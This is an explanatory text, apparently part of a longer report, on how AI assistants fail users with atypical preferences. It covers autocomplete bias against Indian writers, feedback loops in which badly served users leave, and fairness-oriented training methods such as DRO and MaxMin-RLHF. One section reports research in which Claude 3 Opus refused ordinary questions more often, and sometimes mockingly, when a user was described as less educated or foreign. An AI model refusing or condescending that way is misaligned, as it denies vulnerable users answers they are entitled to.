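Users leave most details out of their requests, so an assistant has to fill the gaps with defaults. In the assistant example, every estimate starts from the overall average of 0. If a group's ideal settings average 1, with the same spread as everyone else's, starting from 0 instead of 1 raises its members' expected loss from 1 to 2 when the assistant has no signals, from 0.8 to 1.44 when it has one, and only from 0.10 to 0.11 when it has 36. A wrong default is therefore mostly a problem when the assistant has few signals about a person, provided that it reads their messages correctly.

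Autocomplete often has only the first few words of a text to go on, so it treats almost everyone as a new user. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha tested how well it served people in two countries (*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, 2024; presented in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction).

The researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their respective countries. Each person wrote four short pieces in English. Three were about a favorite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When a writer paused, the model offered up to ten words, which the writer could accept with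 the tab key or ignore by typing on.

| | Indian participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per piece without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per piece with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |
| Suggestions accepted, average per piece | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from AI | 53% | 42% |
| Pieces in which the writer changed or deleted an accepted suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |

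Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the tool gave Americans greater productivity gains, but their evidence is weak. The Indian participants saved slightly more time, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

The claim rests on a measure of productivity per suggestion, which divides a person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted. If two people each write 60 words in three minutes, and one accepts three suggestions while the other accepts six, the second scores half as much, even if the suggestions saved both the same amount of time. Indian participants accepted more suggestions, so this measure would tend to give them lower scores anyway. The researchers left out pieces with more than seven accepted suggestions, but this doesn't remove the problem.

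The difference in editing is also doubtful. The study resampled the data 100 times and then tested the resamples as if they were independent observations, which can make a small difference look highly significant. The estimates for the two groups varied by 4 to 5 points between resamples, so a gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance. People who accept more suggestions also have more opportunities to edit one.

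The evidence about what people wrote is stronger. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favorite food and always Christmas for a festival. For the Indian participants, its first suggestion for a public figure was almost always a Westerner and never the person they wrote about.

In a preliminary check, GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text included some Indian context, so the problem was mainly its default suggestions rather than a lack of information about India. Across both countries, participants accepted 9.2 percent of the suggestions they saw in the first third of a piece and 15.9 percent in the last third, which is consistent with suggestions improving as the model gets more context.

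Indian participants' writing became more generic when they used AI. One person who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with AI, still mentioned lamps and fireworks but accepted suggested phrases about "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". An essay on biryani written without AI described the Malabar style of cooking it and listed raita, lemon pickle and date chutney as accompaniments. One written with AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

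The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell Indian essays from American ones. It was right 90.6 percent of the time when people wrote alone and 83.5 percent when they used suggestions. On the leave requests, which didn't ask about food or festivals, suggestions lowered its accuracy from 82.9 to 60 percent. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55 percent of the time. The suggestions moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing more than they moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing, although both effects were small.

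Correcting grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups. Part of the change could be that the suggestions make everyone's writing blander, since the Americans' essays also became more alike.

There is less evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three Indian participants who used AI named sushi as their favorite food, while none did without it. The share who wrote about Christmas barely changed, from 12.5 to 13.9 percent. The share who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54 to 44 percent, but with 24 people in one group and 36 in the other, the drop could be due to chance.

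Whether the suggestions served Indian participants badly depends on what they wanted. They were earning $2 for the whole study, so finishing sooner may have mattered more to them than describing Diwali well. The study didn't measure whether people thought the finished text expressed what they meant. Someone writing down a family recipe would care much more about losing the nutmeg, but if we judged the suggestions by time saved, we would count that loss as a success.

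Accepting suggestions also makes the text less informative about its writer. About half of what the Indian participants submitted came from GPT-4o, so an assistant that later read their essays to learn about them would partly be learning GPT-4o's defaults. Scott describes a similar case in German forestry, where officials first measured the forest for its timber and then replanted it in uniform rows that were easier to measure.

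### Worse answers for users described as less educated or foreign

Better information about a user's background would probably have improved GPT-4o's suggestions, but in an experiment at MIT, such information made answers worse. For *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put a short biography of the supposed user before each question, varying the user's education, command of English and country.

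Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11 percent of questions when a biography described the user as less educated and a non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. It told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers judged 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1 percent for highly educated users.

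The other two models, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, refused these users no more often than they refused users without a biography. But all three models gave fewer correct answers to less educated users and to non-native speakers on the questions about misconceptions. On the science questions, the drop for less educated users was clear only for Claude.

Claude served these users worse because it responded badly to cues about them, not because it didn't know what they wanted. Everyone asked the same questions in the same words, and the correct answers were the same. Claude could have served these users better by ignoring their biographies, as with the remembered profiles that made its answers worse. More messages from these users would not necessarily have helped, and might have given Claude more cues to react to.

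The biographies were also artificial. Language models wrote many of them, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these may be caricatures that exaggerate the effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since replaced the models tested, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current assistants behave this way.

### Whether another language, local data or stated context helps

Users who write in their own language don't necessarily get answers based on local assumptions. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained and tested in languages such as Arabic still showed a Western bias. Translating a message into English first can obscure an indirect refusal, because "let's see, I'll try" does not sound much like a refusal to an English reader. Singh and colleagues found that models' translation scores did not reliably reflect how well the models understood implied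 meanings. The automatic scores also failed to penalize some fluent translations that missed the intended meaning.

Training on local data has worked better, at least when the system only has to sort requests into known categories. In the 2025 study of explanation requests, a small model became more accurate as its training data included more non-English examples, especially for Telugu. *From Synthetic to Native* (2026) used about 30,000 real customer-service queries to a logistics business, sorted into 17 detailed categories. Small models trained for the task were generally more reliable than large commercial models that were only given instructions.

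Local data doesn't guarantee a better reading of hints. In the test by Singh and colleagues, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters performed best. It beat Sarvam-105B, which is more than three times as large and had dedicated training on Indian languages. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra training was useless. Data from one language may also help with others. *IndoPref* (2025), which presents a dataset of Indonesian speakers' preferences, cites earlier work in which training on human preferences in 23 languages transferred strongly between languages.

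Developers can easily overestimate their progress with these users. *From Synthetic to Native* found that machine-translated test questions often made models look more robust than real queries from native speakers did. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that two multilingual tests, one of mathematical reasoning and one of regional knowledge, ranked chatbots differently than people's preferences did. Scores on each test almost perfectly matched scores on an English test of the same skill, so a model could score higher by reasoning better without understanding its users any better.

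Users can also supply the missing context themselves. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested this with units of measurement and currency in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*. They wrote 3,672 conversations for users from up to ten countries. Each conversation ended with a question about a picture, such as what the temperature was. They scored only the unit of the answer, which for temperature should be Celsius for a French user and Fahrenheit for an American.

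With one clue, such as the name of a French online store, the best model in each family identified the user's country about 80 percent of the time. With two clues, the models almost always identified the country but still often answered in the wrong unit. When users stated their country, the gap narrowed for every model family except Llama.

Telling the model to work out the user's background before answering helped more. The best models then chose the right unit at least as often as they identified the right country, although smaller models still did not. A developer can add this instruction once for everyone, so users don't have to mention their country in every chat.

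When the models in this test had no clues about the user's country, they mostly declined to guess it, and when they did guess, they most often chose the United States. Yet they usually answered in metric, so an American who didn't mention their country would probably get the wrong units.

Units are an unusually easy case because nearly everyone in a country uses the same ones. Country is a much weaker guide to how a person wants to word a leave request or what they like to eat. Moving the default from the world's average to India's would have helped many of the writers in the autocomplete experiment, but it would still not suit everyone. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI chose Christmas as their favorite festival.

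## How badly served users leave and are known even less

A person may stop using an assistant that keeps missing their hints. The assistant then gets no more evidence about that person, and its developer gets less evidence about similar people. If the developer retrains the model on data from the users who remain, the model may serve such people even worse.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models this loop mathematically, and later papers build on its model. Its motivating example is speech recognition, which makes more mistakes with minority accents. People with those accents get discouraged and stop using it, so there are even fewer recordings of their voices for training the next version.

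### How a small lead grows

The model runs in rounds. In each round people use the service, some of them leave, newcomers arrive, and the developer retrains on everyone who is now there. For each group, the number of users next round is the number this round, times the share who stay, plus the new arrivals:

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here λₖ is the expected number of users from group k, Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν is the share who stay, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. The share who stay falls as the loss rises. The developer trains to minimize the average loss over all users, so a larger group has more influence on the result.

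In the simplest example, one group wants the answer −1 and the other wants +1, and the system must give everyone the same answer, like the shared briefing for A and B. A user's loss is the squared distance between the answer they get and the answer they want, and the share of users who stay is e^(−loss). Training to minimize the average loss produces the average of the answers current users want. The table shows what happens as the +1 group grows.

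| Share of users who want +1 | Answer | Loss, +1 group | Loss, −1 group | Share who stay, +1 group | Share who stay, −1 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 37% | 37% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 53% | 24% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 78% | 11% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.01 | 3.61 | 99% | 3% |

Newcomers arrive in equal numbers from both groups, which pulls the shares back toward 50 percent. To see whether this pull is strong enough, Hashimoto and colleagues compare two quantities. The first measures how much the groups' losses change when the mix of users shifts slightly, and its value is 4. The second measures how much of that change the population can absorb, and its value is about 3.4. This second quantity equals the number of groups (2) times the share of users who leave each round (0.63), divided by how quickly the share who stay falls as loss rises (0.37). It is larger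 when turnover is fast, because newcomers replace more of the existing users, and smaller when users react strongly to bad answers.

Because 4 is more than 3.4, equal shares are unstable. If the group that wants +1 gets ahead by 20 users through luck, its lead grows to about 22 in the next round and 54 after ten rounds. Eventually the answer is close to +1 and nearly everyone who wants +1 stays. About 98 percent of those who want −1 leave after each round, so almost all the users who want −1 are newcomers.

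The example is even less stable if loss is the plain distance from the ideal answer. Training to minimize average loss then moves the model's answer exactly to the larger group's ideal as soon as that group has one extra member. No retention function can keep the groups' shares equal, even if badly served users rarely leave.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that started out fair. Two groups of equal size each supplied 1,000 newcomers per round, and one dividing line classified both groups accurately. A different line was slightly more accurate for each group but would have been right only half the time for the other. Users left in proportion to their group's error rate. The classifier used the shared line at first, but chance differences in accuracy left slightly fewer people in one group, and retraining tilted the line toward the one that suited the other group. In most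 runs, accuracy for the shrinking group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. In their main illustration, that group had almost disappeared from the data after 500 rounds.

The group's share of users falls to nearly zero, but its size does not, because 1,000 new members still arrive every round. If half the group leaves each round, it settles at about 2,000 members. A group with the same arrivals but a 1 percent error rate would grow toward 100,000.

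### Training for the worst mix of users

Hashimoto and colleagues propose *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) as a remedy. It trains the model for the worst mix of users within a set distance of the observed mix, instead of for the average.

They measure distance with the chi-square divergence. They divide each example's weight in the new mix by its weight in the observed mix, subtract 1, and square the result. The average of these squares over the observed data is the distance. All the mixes within a given distance form a "ball" around the observed mix, with that distance as its radius.

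Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of users. A mix containing only that group gives its members 5 times their observed weight, which is a relative change of 4, so a radius of 4², or 16, is enough to include that mix. In general, a radius of (1/share − 1)² is enough to include a mix containing only a given minority group. The model's loss on the worst mix in the ball is at least as high as its loss on this group, so reducing the worst-mix loss lowers the maximum possible loss for the group.

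The radius of 16 is larger than it needs to be. Everyone outside the group has a relative change of −1, so the average of the squares is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1, or 4. A ball of radius 16 also contains mixes made up entirely of the worst-served 6 percent of users. Using it therefore protects smaller groups than the developer intended and makes service somewhat worse for everyone else.

The method does not require the developer to know who belongs to which group. This matters because a speech recognition company rarely has reliable records of its users' accents. The method sets a threshold, ignores every example with a loss below it, and counts each of the others as the square of the amount by which its loss exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 1, losses of 0.8, 1.5 and 3 count as 0, 0.25 and 4. Any group with high losses gets more weight, whatever its members have in common. The developer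 only has to decide how small a group the method should protect.

In the example with −1 and +1, suppose the groups have split 80 to 20. Training for the average gives the answer 0.6, while DRO gives 0, because any other answer would do worse if all users came from the group farther from it. Both groups then stay at the same rate, and because they arrive in equal numbers, their shares gradually become equal again. But members of the larger group now stay only 37 percent of the time, instead of 85.

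DRO was also stable in the classifier simulation, where it kept accuracy at about 80 percent. Even when the smaller group made up 1 percent of the data, its accuracy was 75 percent. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a group can't fall below a chosen minimum share if it starts above that share and supplies more than that share of newcomers, and if the loss on the worst mix stays low enough. They admit that the last condition is hard to check in practice.

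Besides neglected groups, high losses can also come from mislabeled data or from examples someone corrupted on purpose, and DRO gives those more weight too. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the groups it picks out may differ from those known to have suffered discrimination.

### Autocomplete in two dialects

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the idea on people using an autocomplete system trained on 366,361 tweets. An earlier project had sorted the tweets into African-American English and Standard American English by estimating the writers' demographic group. They set the share of African-American English at five levels from 10 to 90 percent, and at each level trained one system to perform well on average and one with DRO. Both were bigram models, which predict each word from the word before it and are far simpler than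 today's language models.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects using an on-screen keyboard and the system's suggestions. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. The researchers assigned 50 workers to each combination of system and dialect, for 1,000 tasks in all. They used the answers to simulate how the number of users in each group would change over time.

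In the simulation, DRO raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0, and the share of users who stayed from 70 to 85 percent. Satisfaction and retention for Standard American English fell slightly. With steady arrivals, a group's size settles at the number of arrivals divided by the share who leave, so cutting departures from 30 to 15 percent doubles the group's eventual size.

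Workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. The training loss didn't reflect this preference, which may explain why DRO pleased them more than the researchers expected.

The experiment is decent evidence that the training method affects how much people like the suggestions. It is much weaker evidence of a loop, because nobody left. The researchers measured retention with a yes-or-no question to people paid to copy strangers' tweets, whether or not those people spoke the dialect. For mixes they hadn't tested, they estimated results using a method that only allows retention to move in one direction as a dialect's share grows, so part of the pattern the simulation is meant to illustrate is built into it.

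### Fairness rules that tie groups together

Some common fairness rules can make one group of users dwindle when a developer adds them to each round of training to counter this loop. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) shows this for a system that accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold, such as software that verifies speakers by their voices. Users leave at a rate that depends on how the system treats their group.

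Suppose the most accurate threshold is 60 for one group and 40 for the other. With separate thresholds, each group gets its best one, whichever group is larger. If both groups must share a threshold, it has to be a compromise, and training for the average puts it closer to the larger group's best threshold. The smaller group then makes up a larger share of the departures, and the next compromise is even worse for it. Zhang and colleagues prove that under these conditions, once the groups' shares start to change, they keep changing in the same direction.

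Rules that require equal acceptance rates or equal false-positive rates have the same effect. They allow different thresholds for each group, but raising one means raising the other. In simulations of each rule, one group came to dominate the system even in some cases where the other group supplied more newcomers.

In the long run, each group's size is proportional to its arrivals divided by its departure rate. If equal numbers join both groups each round, but 10 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other leave, the first group ends up four times as large. A rule prevents this only if it equalizes whatever makes people leave. When people leave because of errors, requiring equal error rates keeps the groups in the same proportion as their arrivals. Requiring equal acceptance rates doesn't, because acceptance rates aren't why people leave.

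Equal error rates may not be good for anyone, since a developer can achieve them by making service worse for the better-served group. Both groups then shrink while their proportions stay the same. The rule also works only if the developer has correctly identified why people leave, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually have incomplete information about this. They didn't observe real users leaving, but simulated departures using either invented data or a standard dataset of people's incomes.

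### The loop for a single user

A chat assistant can give different people different answers, so one user doesn't have to lose when another gains. But the loop can still operate through each user's own signals. A user who gets poor answers uses the assistant less, which gives it fewer signals about their interests, so its answers stay poor. This resembles credit score hysteresis, except that the user rejects the assistant instead of being rejected by a lender.

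In the original assistant example, suppose a user sends one signal with each visit and returns after each answer with probability e^(−L/10), where L is the expected loss of that answer. After four answers, 94 percent of people whose ideal setting is exactly average are still using the assistant, but only 36 percent of people whose ideal setting is 2. The shares that reach 36 signals, like A, are 57 and 11 percent. By then the assistant serves both groups almost equally well, but most of the people with the unusual setting left long before.

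These departures also distort the assistant's picture of the population. If equal numbers of both kinds joined, about 84 percent of established users would be average. A developer who studied only established users would underestimate how much people's needs vary, and the assistant would shrink newcomers' signals more strongly toward the average. If it assumed half the true variance, someone with an ideal of 2 would lose 3.2 after their first message instead of 2.7, and would be more likely to leave.

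Because the assistant keeps people's old signals, it still improves for those who stay but use it less, though more slowly. Its answers get worse only if the old signals go out of date. Suppose signals are useful for a year. Someone who sends three a month always has 36 useful signals and an expected loss of 0.1. If that person cuts back to one every three months, the loss eventually rises to 0.5.

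Users can also stop using an assistant for just one kind of task. Someone who got bland drafts of a difficult letter may keep using the assistant for recipes. It will then learn a lot about their cooking and nothing about how they write.

### Which links have been measured in AI assistants

The best evidence that bad answers reduce use is an experiment with 577 people. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had participants use a generative AI system for making diagrams, and planted errors in 10, 30 or 50 percent of its output. People who saw more errors used it less. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. This is good evidence that errors reduce use, but a short experiment can't show whether people would give up on an assistant permanently.

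People also cut conversations short for other reasons. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) studied visitors to compar:IA, a website for comparing chatbots, and found that slower first answers led to fewer follow-up questions. Later in a conversation, the effect was less clear. When an answer took about 2.7 times as long as usual, people were 3.7 percentage points less likely to continue. But an estimate based on delays caused by busy providers, which better isolates cause and effect, was only 1.6 points, and the true effect could easily be zero.

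The next link, from less use to fewer signals, is almost self-evident. The flight-booking experiment supports the link from fewer signals to worse answers, but its users were simulated.

Records of real use give little support to the loop as a whole. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 people who seem to have started using Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. People who used it on more days completed more of their tasks, as we would expect if the loop existed. But this was true from their first conversations, before Copilot could have learned much about them. Over the whole period, individual users' completion rates rose by only 0 to 2 percent, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes in individuals' behavior.

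This looks more like sorting than learning. People whom Copilot served well from the start may have kept returning, which would involve only the first link. Or people with clear, practical tasks may be both easier to help and more likely to return. A similar selection effect could explain why established Claude users succeed more often.

The completion measure is also weak. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each task was complete, and two human annotators agreed with each other on only 62 percent of a sample. In public chat logs that the researchers checked, most conversations labeled incomplete had no real task, such as those where someone just wrote "Hi". The data can also test the full loop only to the extent that Copilot carried information from one conversation to the next.

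The first few conversations seem to affect how long people stay. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), an analysis of chat logs, people whose early messages were more varied kept using the service longer. Each 0.01 increase in the measure of variety predicted 4 to 6 percent more days of use. Trying different approaches may help people find something that works before they give up, but people who already planned to use a chatbot a lot may also experiment more.

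The loop may not show up in success rates. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 100 people ask each of two models for a routine email. Both models succeed 90 percent of the time, but the first usually writes a generic email and the second an excellent one. People who get an excellent email come back with a difficult request, those who get a generic one make another routine request, and those who get an unusable one leave.

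| | Model with generic emails | Model with excellent emails |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Second-round requests, routine and difficult | 80 and 10 | 10 and 80 |
| Second-round success rate | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The second model is at least as good as the first at everything, yet it has a lower success rate because users trust it with harder work. Similarly, a company's figures can improve when badly served people leave or stop asking for the things the assistant does badly. Li calls for studies of how people change the tasks they attempt and avoid when a company deploys a new model. Without such studies, it remains a plausible conjecture that AI assistants are subject to the complete loop, in which badly served users leave and are then known even less.

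### What can stop the loop

New arrivals keep a group from disappearing, but as the simulation showed, they don't necessarily keep its share from collapsing. They protect its share much better if satisfied users also leave sometimes. In the example with −1 and +1, suppose a fifth of the users who would otherwise stay leave each round for unrelated reasons. The second quantity then rises from 3.4 to 4.8, which is more than 4, so equal shares become stable and a small lead shrinks by about 12 percent a round. Real services all lose some satisfied users, so the loop is less inevitable than the original example suggests, although fewer newcomers may arrive if unhappy users warn their friends.

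A rival service can help the people who leave. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) analyzes several services that each retrain on their own users while people move toward whichever serves them best. In the only strongly stable outcomes, each group settles on a single service. With two services in the −1 and +1 example, one can answer −1 and the other +1, so everybody gets exactly what they want, which is much better than a single fair service that gives everyone 0. But this requires enough services for the different groups, and some people may opt out altogether. People who switch also become newcomers again, unless they can take their history with them.

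Some users can't leave, perhaps because their employer chose the assistant. These captive users keep supplying signals however bad the answers are, which stops the loop. Dean and colleagues include a milder case in which a group always gives one service 20 percent of its use. Captivity doesn't fix the poor service, though, and it removes one of the developer's reasons to fix it. Captive users can also use the assistant as little as possible and reveal very little.

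Learning from similar users helps early, when people are most likely to leave. If an assistant could tell from the first message that someone belonged to a group whose ideal settings were all close to 2, it would start near 2 and that person would have little reason to give up. This requires enough people from the group to have stayed or left useful data behind, so it works best before many of them have left.

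Saturation protects people the assistant already knows well. If a user's useful signals fall from 36 to 18, their expected loss rises from 0.1 to 0.18, while a fall from 4 to 2 raises it from 0.5 to 0.67. Saturation doesn't stop the loop between groups when they have to share an answer. In the −1 and +1 example, the developer already knows exactly what both groups want, so more data would change nothing. Stopping the loop there requires a system that can give the groups different answers.

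Even a much better model may not bring people back. Li points out that users who have learned to avoid difficult requests may keep avoiding them after an upgrade, so a test of the new model on these users could show no improvement. They might need an announcement or a friend's recommendation before they try again.

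## Training a model for its worst-served group

Before an assistant has any signals from a new user, its behavior comes from training, much of which relies on other people's judgments of which answers are better. When these people disagree, the usual method favors the majority's judgments. Since 2024, researchers have proposed methods for training a model to serve its worst-served group as well as possible.

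### Why one reward model fits the majority

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The developer starts with a model trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on good example answers. The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores answers. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for changing its outputs too much.

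Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that someone prefers the first is e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)). Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a one-point lead gives 73 percent.

A single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons gives each answer one score, whoever is reading it. Suppose 80 percent of the people comparing answers pick the longer one 90 percent of the time, and the other 20 percent pick the shorter one 90 percent of the time. The longer answer then wins 74 percent of comparisons, so a perfectly trained reward model scores it about 1.05 points higher. It therefore predicts a 74 percent chance that any reader will prefer the longer answer, which is 16 percentage points too low for the majority and 64 too high for the minority.

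The last step of training makes this much worse. In theory, it multiplies the model's odds of writing one answer instead of another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in scores and β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model wrote long and short answers equally often and β is 0.1, the finished model writes about 35,000 long answers for every short one. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the reward model already matches the overall choices exactly.

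*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. The minimum distance between a single reward model and the one that would suit a particular group grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks. With two groups split 80 to 20, this minimum is four times as large for the minority. The paper also derives a minimum for how much worse the finished language model serves the group. That proof seems to drop a square in its last step, so the true minimum is lower than the published one, although it still grows as a group gets smaller or more unusual.

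Equal weights are also hard to achieve with this kind of data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that nobody can learn an answer's average value to people from anonymous comparisons. For example, a longer answer might win 63 percent of the time because everyone slightly prefers it, or because half of the people need it badly while the other half mildly prefer the shorter one. Its average benefit is about eight times as large in the second case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the comparisons come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model follows an implicit rule for combining the contractors' preferences, not society's.

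### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues train a separate reward model for each group. Developers often have no record of who belongs to which group, so the method infers group membership from people's choices. The developer chooses the number of groups and then alternates between two steps. The first assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts all of that person's choices. The second retrains each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it. The process ends when the assignments stop changing.

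The developer then trains one language model for everybody by applying maximin to groups. In each round, the method estimates each group's reward under the current model, finds the group with the lowest reward, and updates the model to raise that group's reward.

In a small test with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, 80 percent of simulated people wanted positive film reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the first group hardly cared about length and the second didn't care about sentiment, so a short, positive review suited everyone.

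A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and groups with opposite tastes. In one pair of groups, all simulated by GPT-4, half the people wanted answers that an elementary school student could understand, and half wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The researchers also trained ordinary single reward models on unequal mixtures of the two groups. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by a group's taste, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

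| Training method (ratio of simple-answer to expert-answer people) | Reward model accuracy, simple-answer group | Reward model accuracy, expert-answer group | Win rate, simple-answer group | Win rate, expert-answer group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
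| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | n/a | n/a | 57.5% | 60.0% |

With a 10 to 1 mixture, the single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. This is good evidence of the problem, but the evidence for the remedy is weaker. MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with the first row, over which it gained 8 points for one group and 1.5 for the other. For two other pairs of groups, the gains over an equal mixture were about 1 to 3 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so each prompt counted for 2 points.

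The method found everyone's correct group within four rounds, but the test was unusually easy because the simulated people had sharply opposed tastes and the researchers set the number of groups to two. Real groups have overlapping tastes. Suppose people in one group pick the longer answer 60 percent of the time and people in the other pick it 40 percent of the time. Even with perfect reward models, someone who has made one comparison has a 40 percent chance of being put in the wrong group, and after nine comparisons the chance is still 27 percent. People who have revealed little are therefore more likely to help train a reward model for another group's tastes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work arguing that choices between two answers can be insufficient to separate hidden groups at all, and that developers need richer feedback, such as comparisons of three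 answers.

"Lowest reward" is also ambiguous. Adding 5 points to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between scores, but it could change which group appears worst off. The developer has to put the groups' scores on a common scale before using maximin to compare them.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids separate reward models by building on *direct preference optimization* (DPO). The formula for the finished model's odds uses an answer's score to determine how much more likely training should make that answer. DPO reverses the formula and calculates the score from the change in likelihood. It can therefore train the language model directly, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

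Their method needs to know each person's group, which it adds to the prompt. It gives every group a weight and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, in proportion to how much data it has, and pick one of its comparisons.
2. Calculate the model's loss on that comparison, which is high when the model favors the rejected answer.
3. Increase the group's weight by more the higher the loss, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
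4. Update the model on that comparison, in proportion to the group's new weight.

Steps 3 and 4 also correct for the amount of data, so a small group doesn't lose out just because the method picks it less often. Suppose two groups of equal size start with weights of 0.5 each, and their losses stay at about 0.69 and 0.33. With a step size of 0.01, their weights after 500 rounds are about 0.86 and 0.14.

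Ramesh and colleagues tested this on *GlobalOpinionQA*, a collection of 2,554 survey questions with answers from many countries. They trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on data from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). The preferred answer was a country's most popular one, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. Their method added group weights to a variant of DPO that is less prone to overconfidence. Compared with the same variant without the weights, it lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country, and made the losses more equal across countries.

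The worst-served countries were the second and fifth. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, which had far more data than India or China. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the original model already performed poorly on these two groups. The problem seems to be mainly that their preferences were hard to infer from the data, rather than that there was too little data, and reweighting by the amount of data alone wouldn't have fixed it. In a simulation where groups differed only in size, this reweighting did nearly as well as the new method.

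This test measures how well a model serves a country by whether it matches the country's most popular answer. If 45 percent of people in Egypt choose one option and the rest divide among the others, the method treats that option as Egypt's answer and counts the choices of the other 55 percent as wrong. It can therefore improve service for the worst-served group without helping the worst-served people.

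### Maximin for the shared briefing

The two-person example shows what maximin can and can't do for someone the assistant hardly knows. The assistant's estimates are +1.8 for A and −0.4 for B, and its remaining uncertainty adds 0.1 to A's expected loss and 0.8 to B's. If it writes one briefing with level of detail x, their expected losses are:

A: (x − 1.8)² + 0.1

B: (x + 0.4)² + 0.8

Equal weights lead to x = 0.7, where B has the higher loss. Maximin moves the briefing toward B until the two losses are equal, at about 0.54.

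| Rule | Level of detail | A's expected loss | B's expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 1.31 | 2.01 | 3.32 |
| Maximin | 0.54 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 3.37 |

Maximin gives B more influence but adds no evidence about what B wants. It uses the same shrunken estimate of B's ideal, so it doesn't move the briefing to 0, halfway between the two raw averages. If B's ideal really is −2, B's actual loss falls only from 7.29 to 6.46.

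A's loss is modest here, but maximin takes no account of how many people share it. Suppose nine people have A's estimate and one has B's. Weighting all ten equally now puts the briefing at 1.58, with expected losses of 0.15 for each of the nine and 4.72 for B. Under maximin the briefing stays at 0.54, which lowers B's expected loss by about 3 compared with equal weighting but raises the combined expected loss of the other nine by nearly 14.

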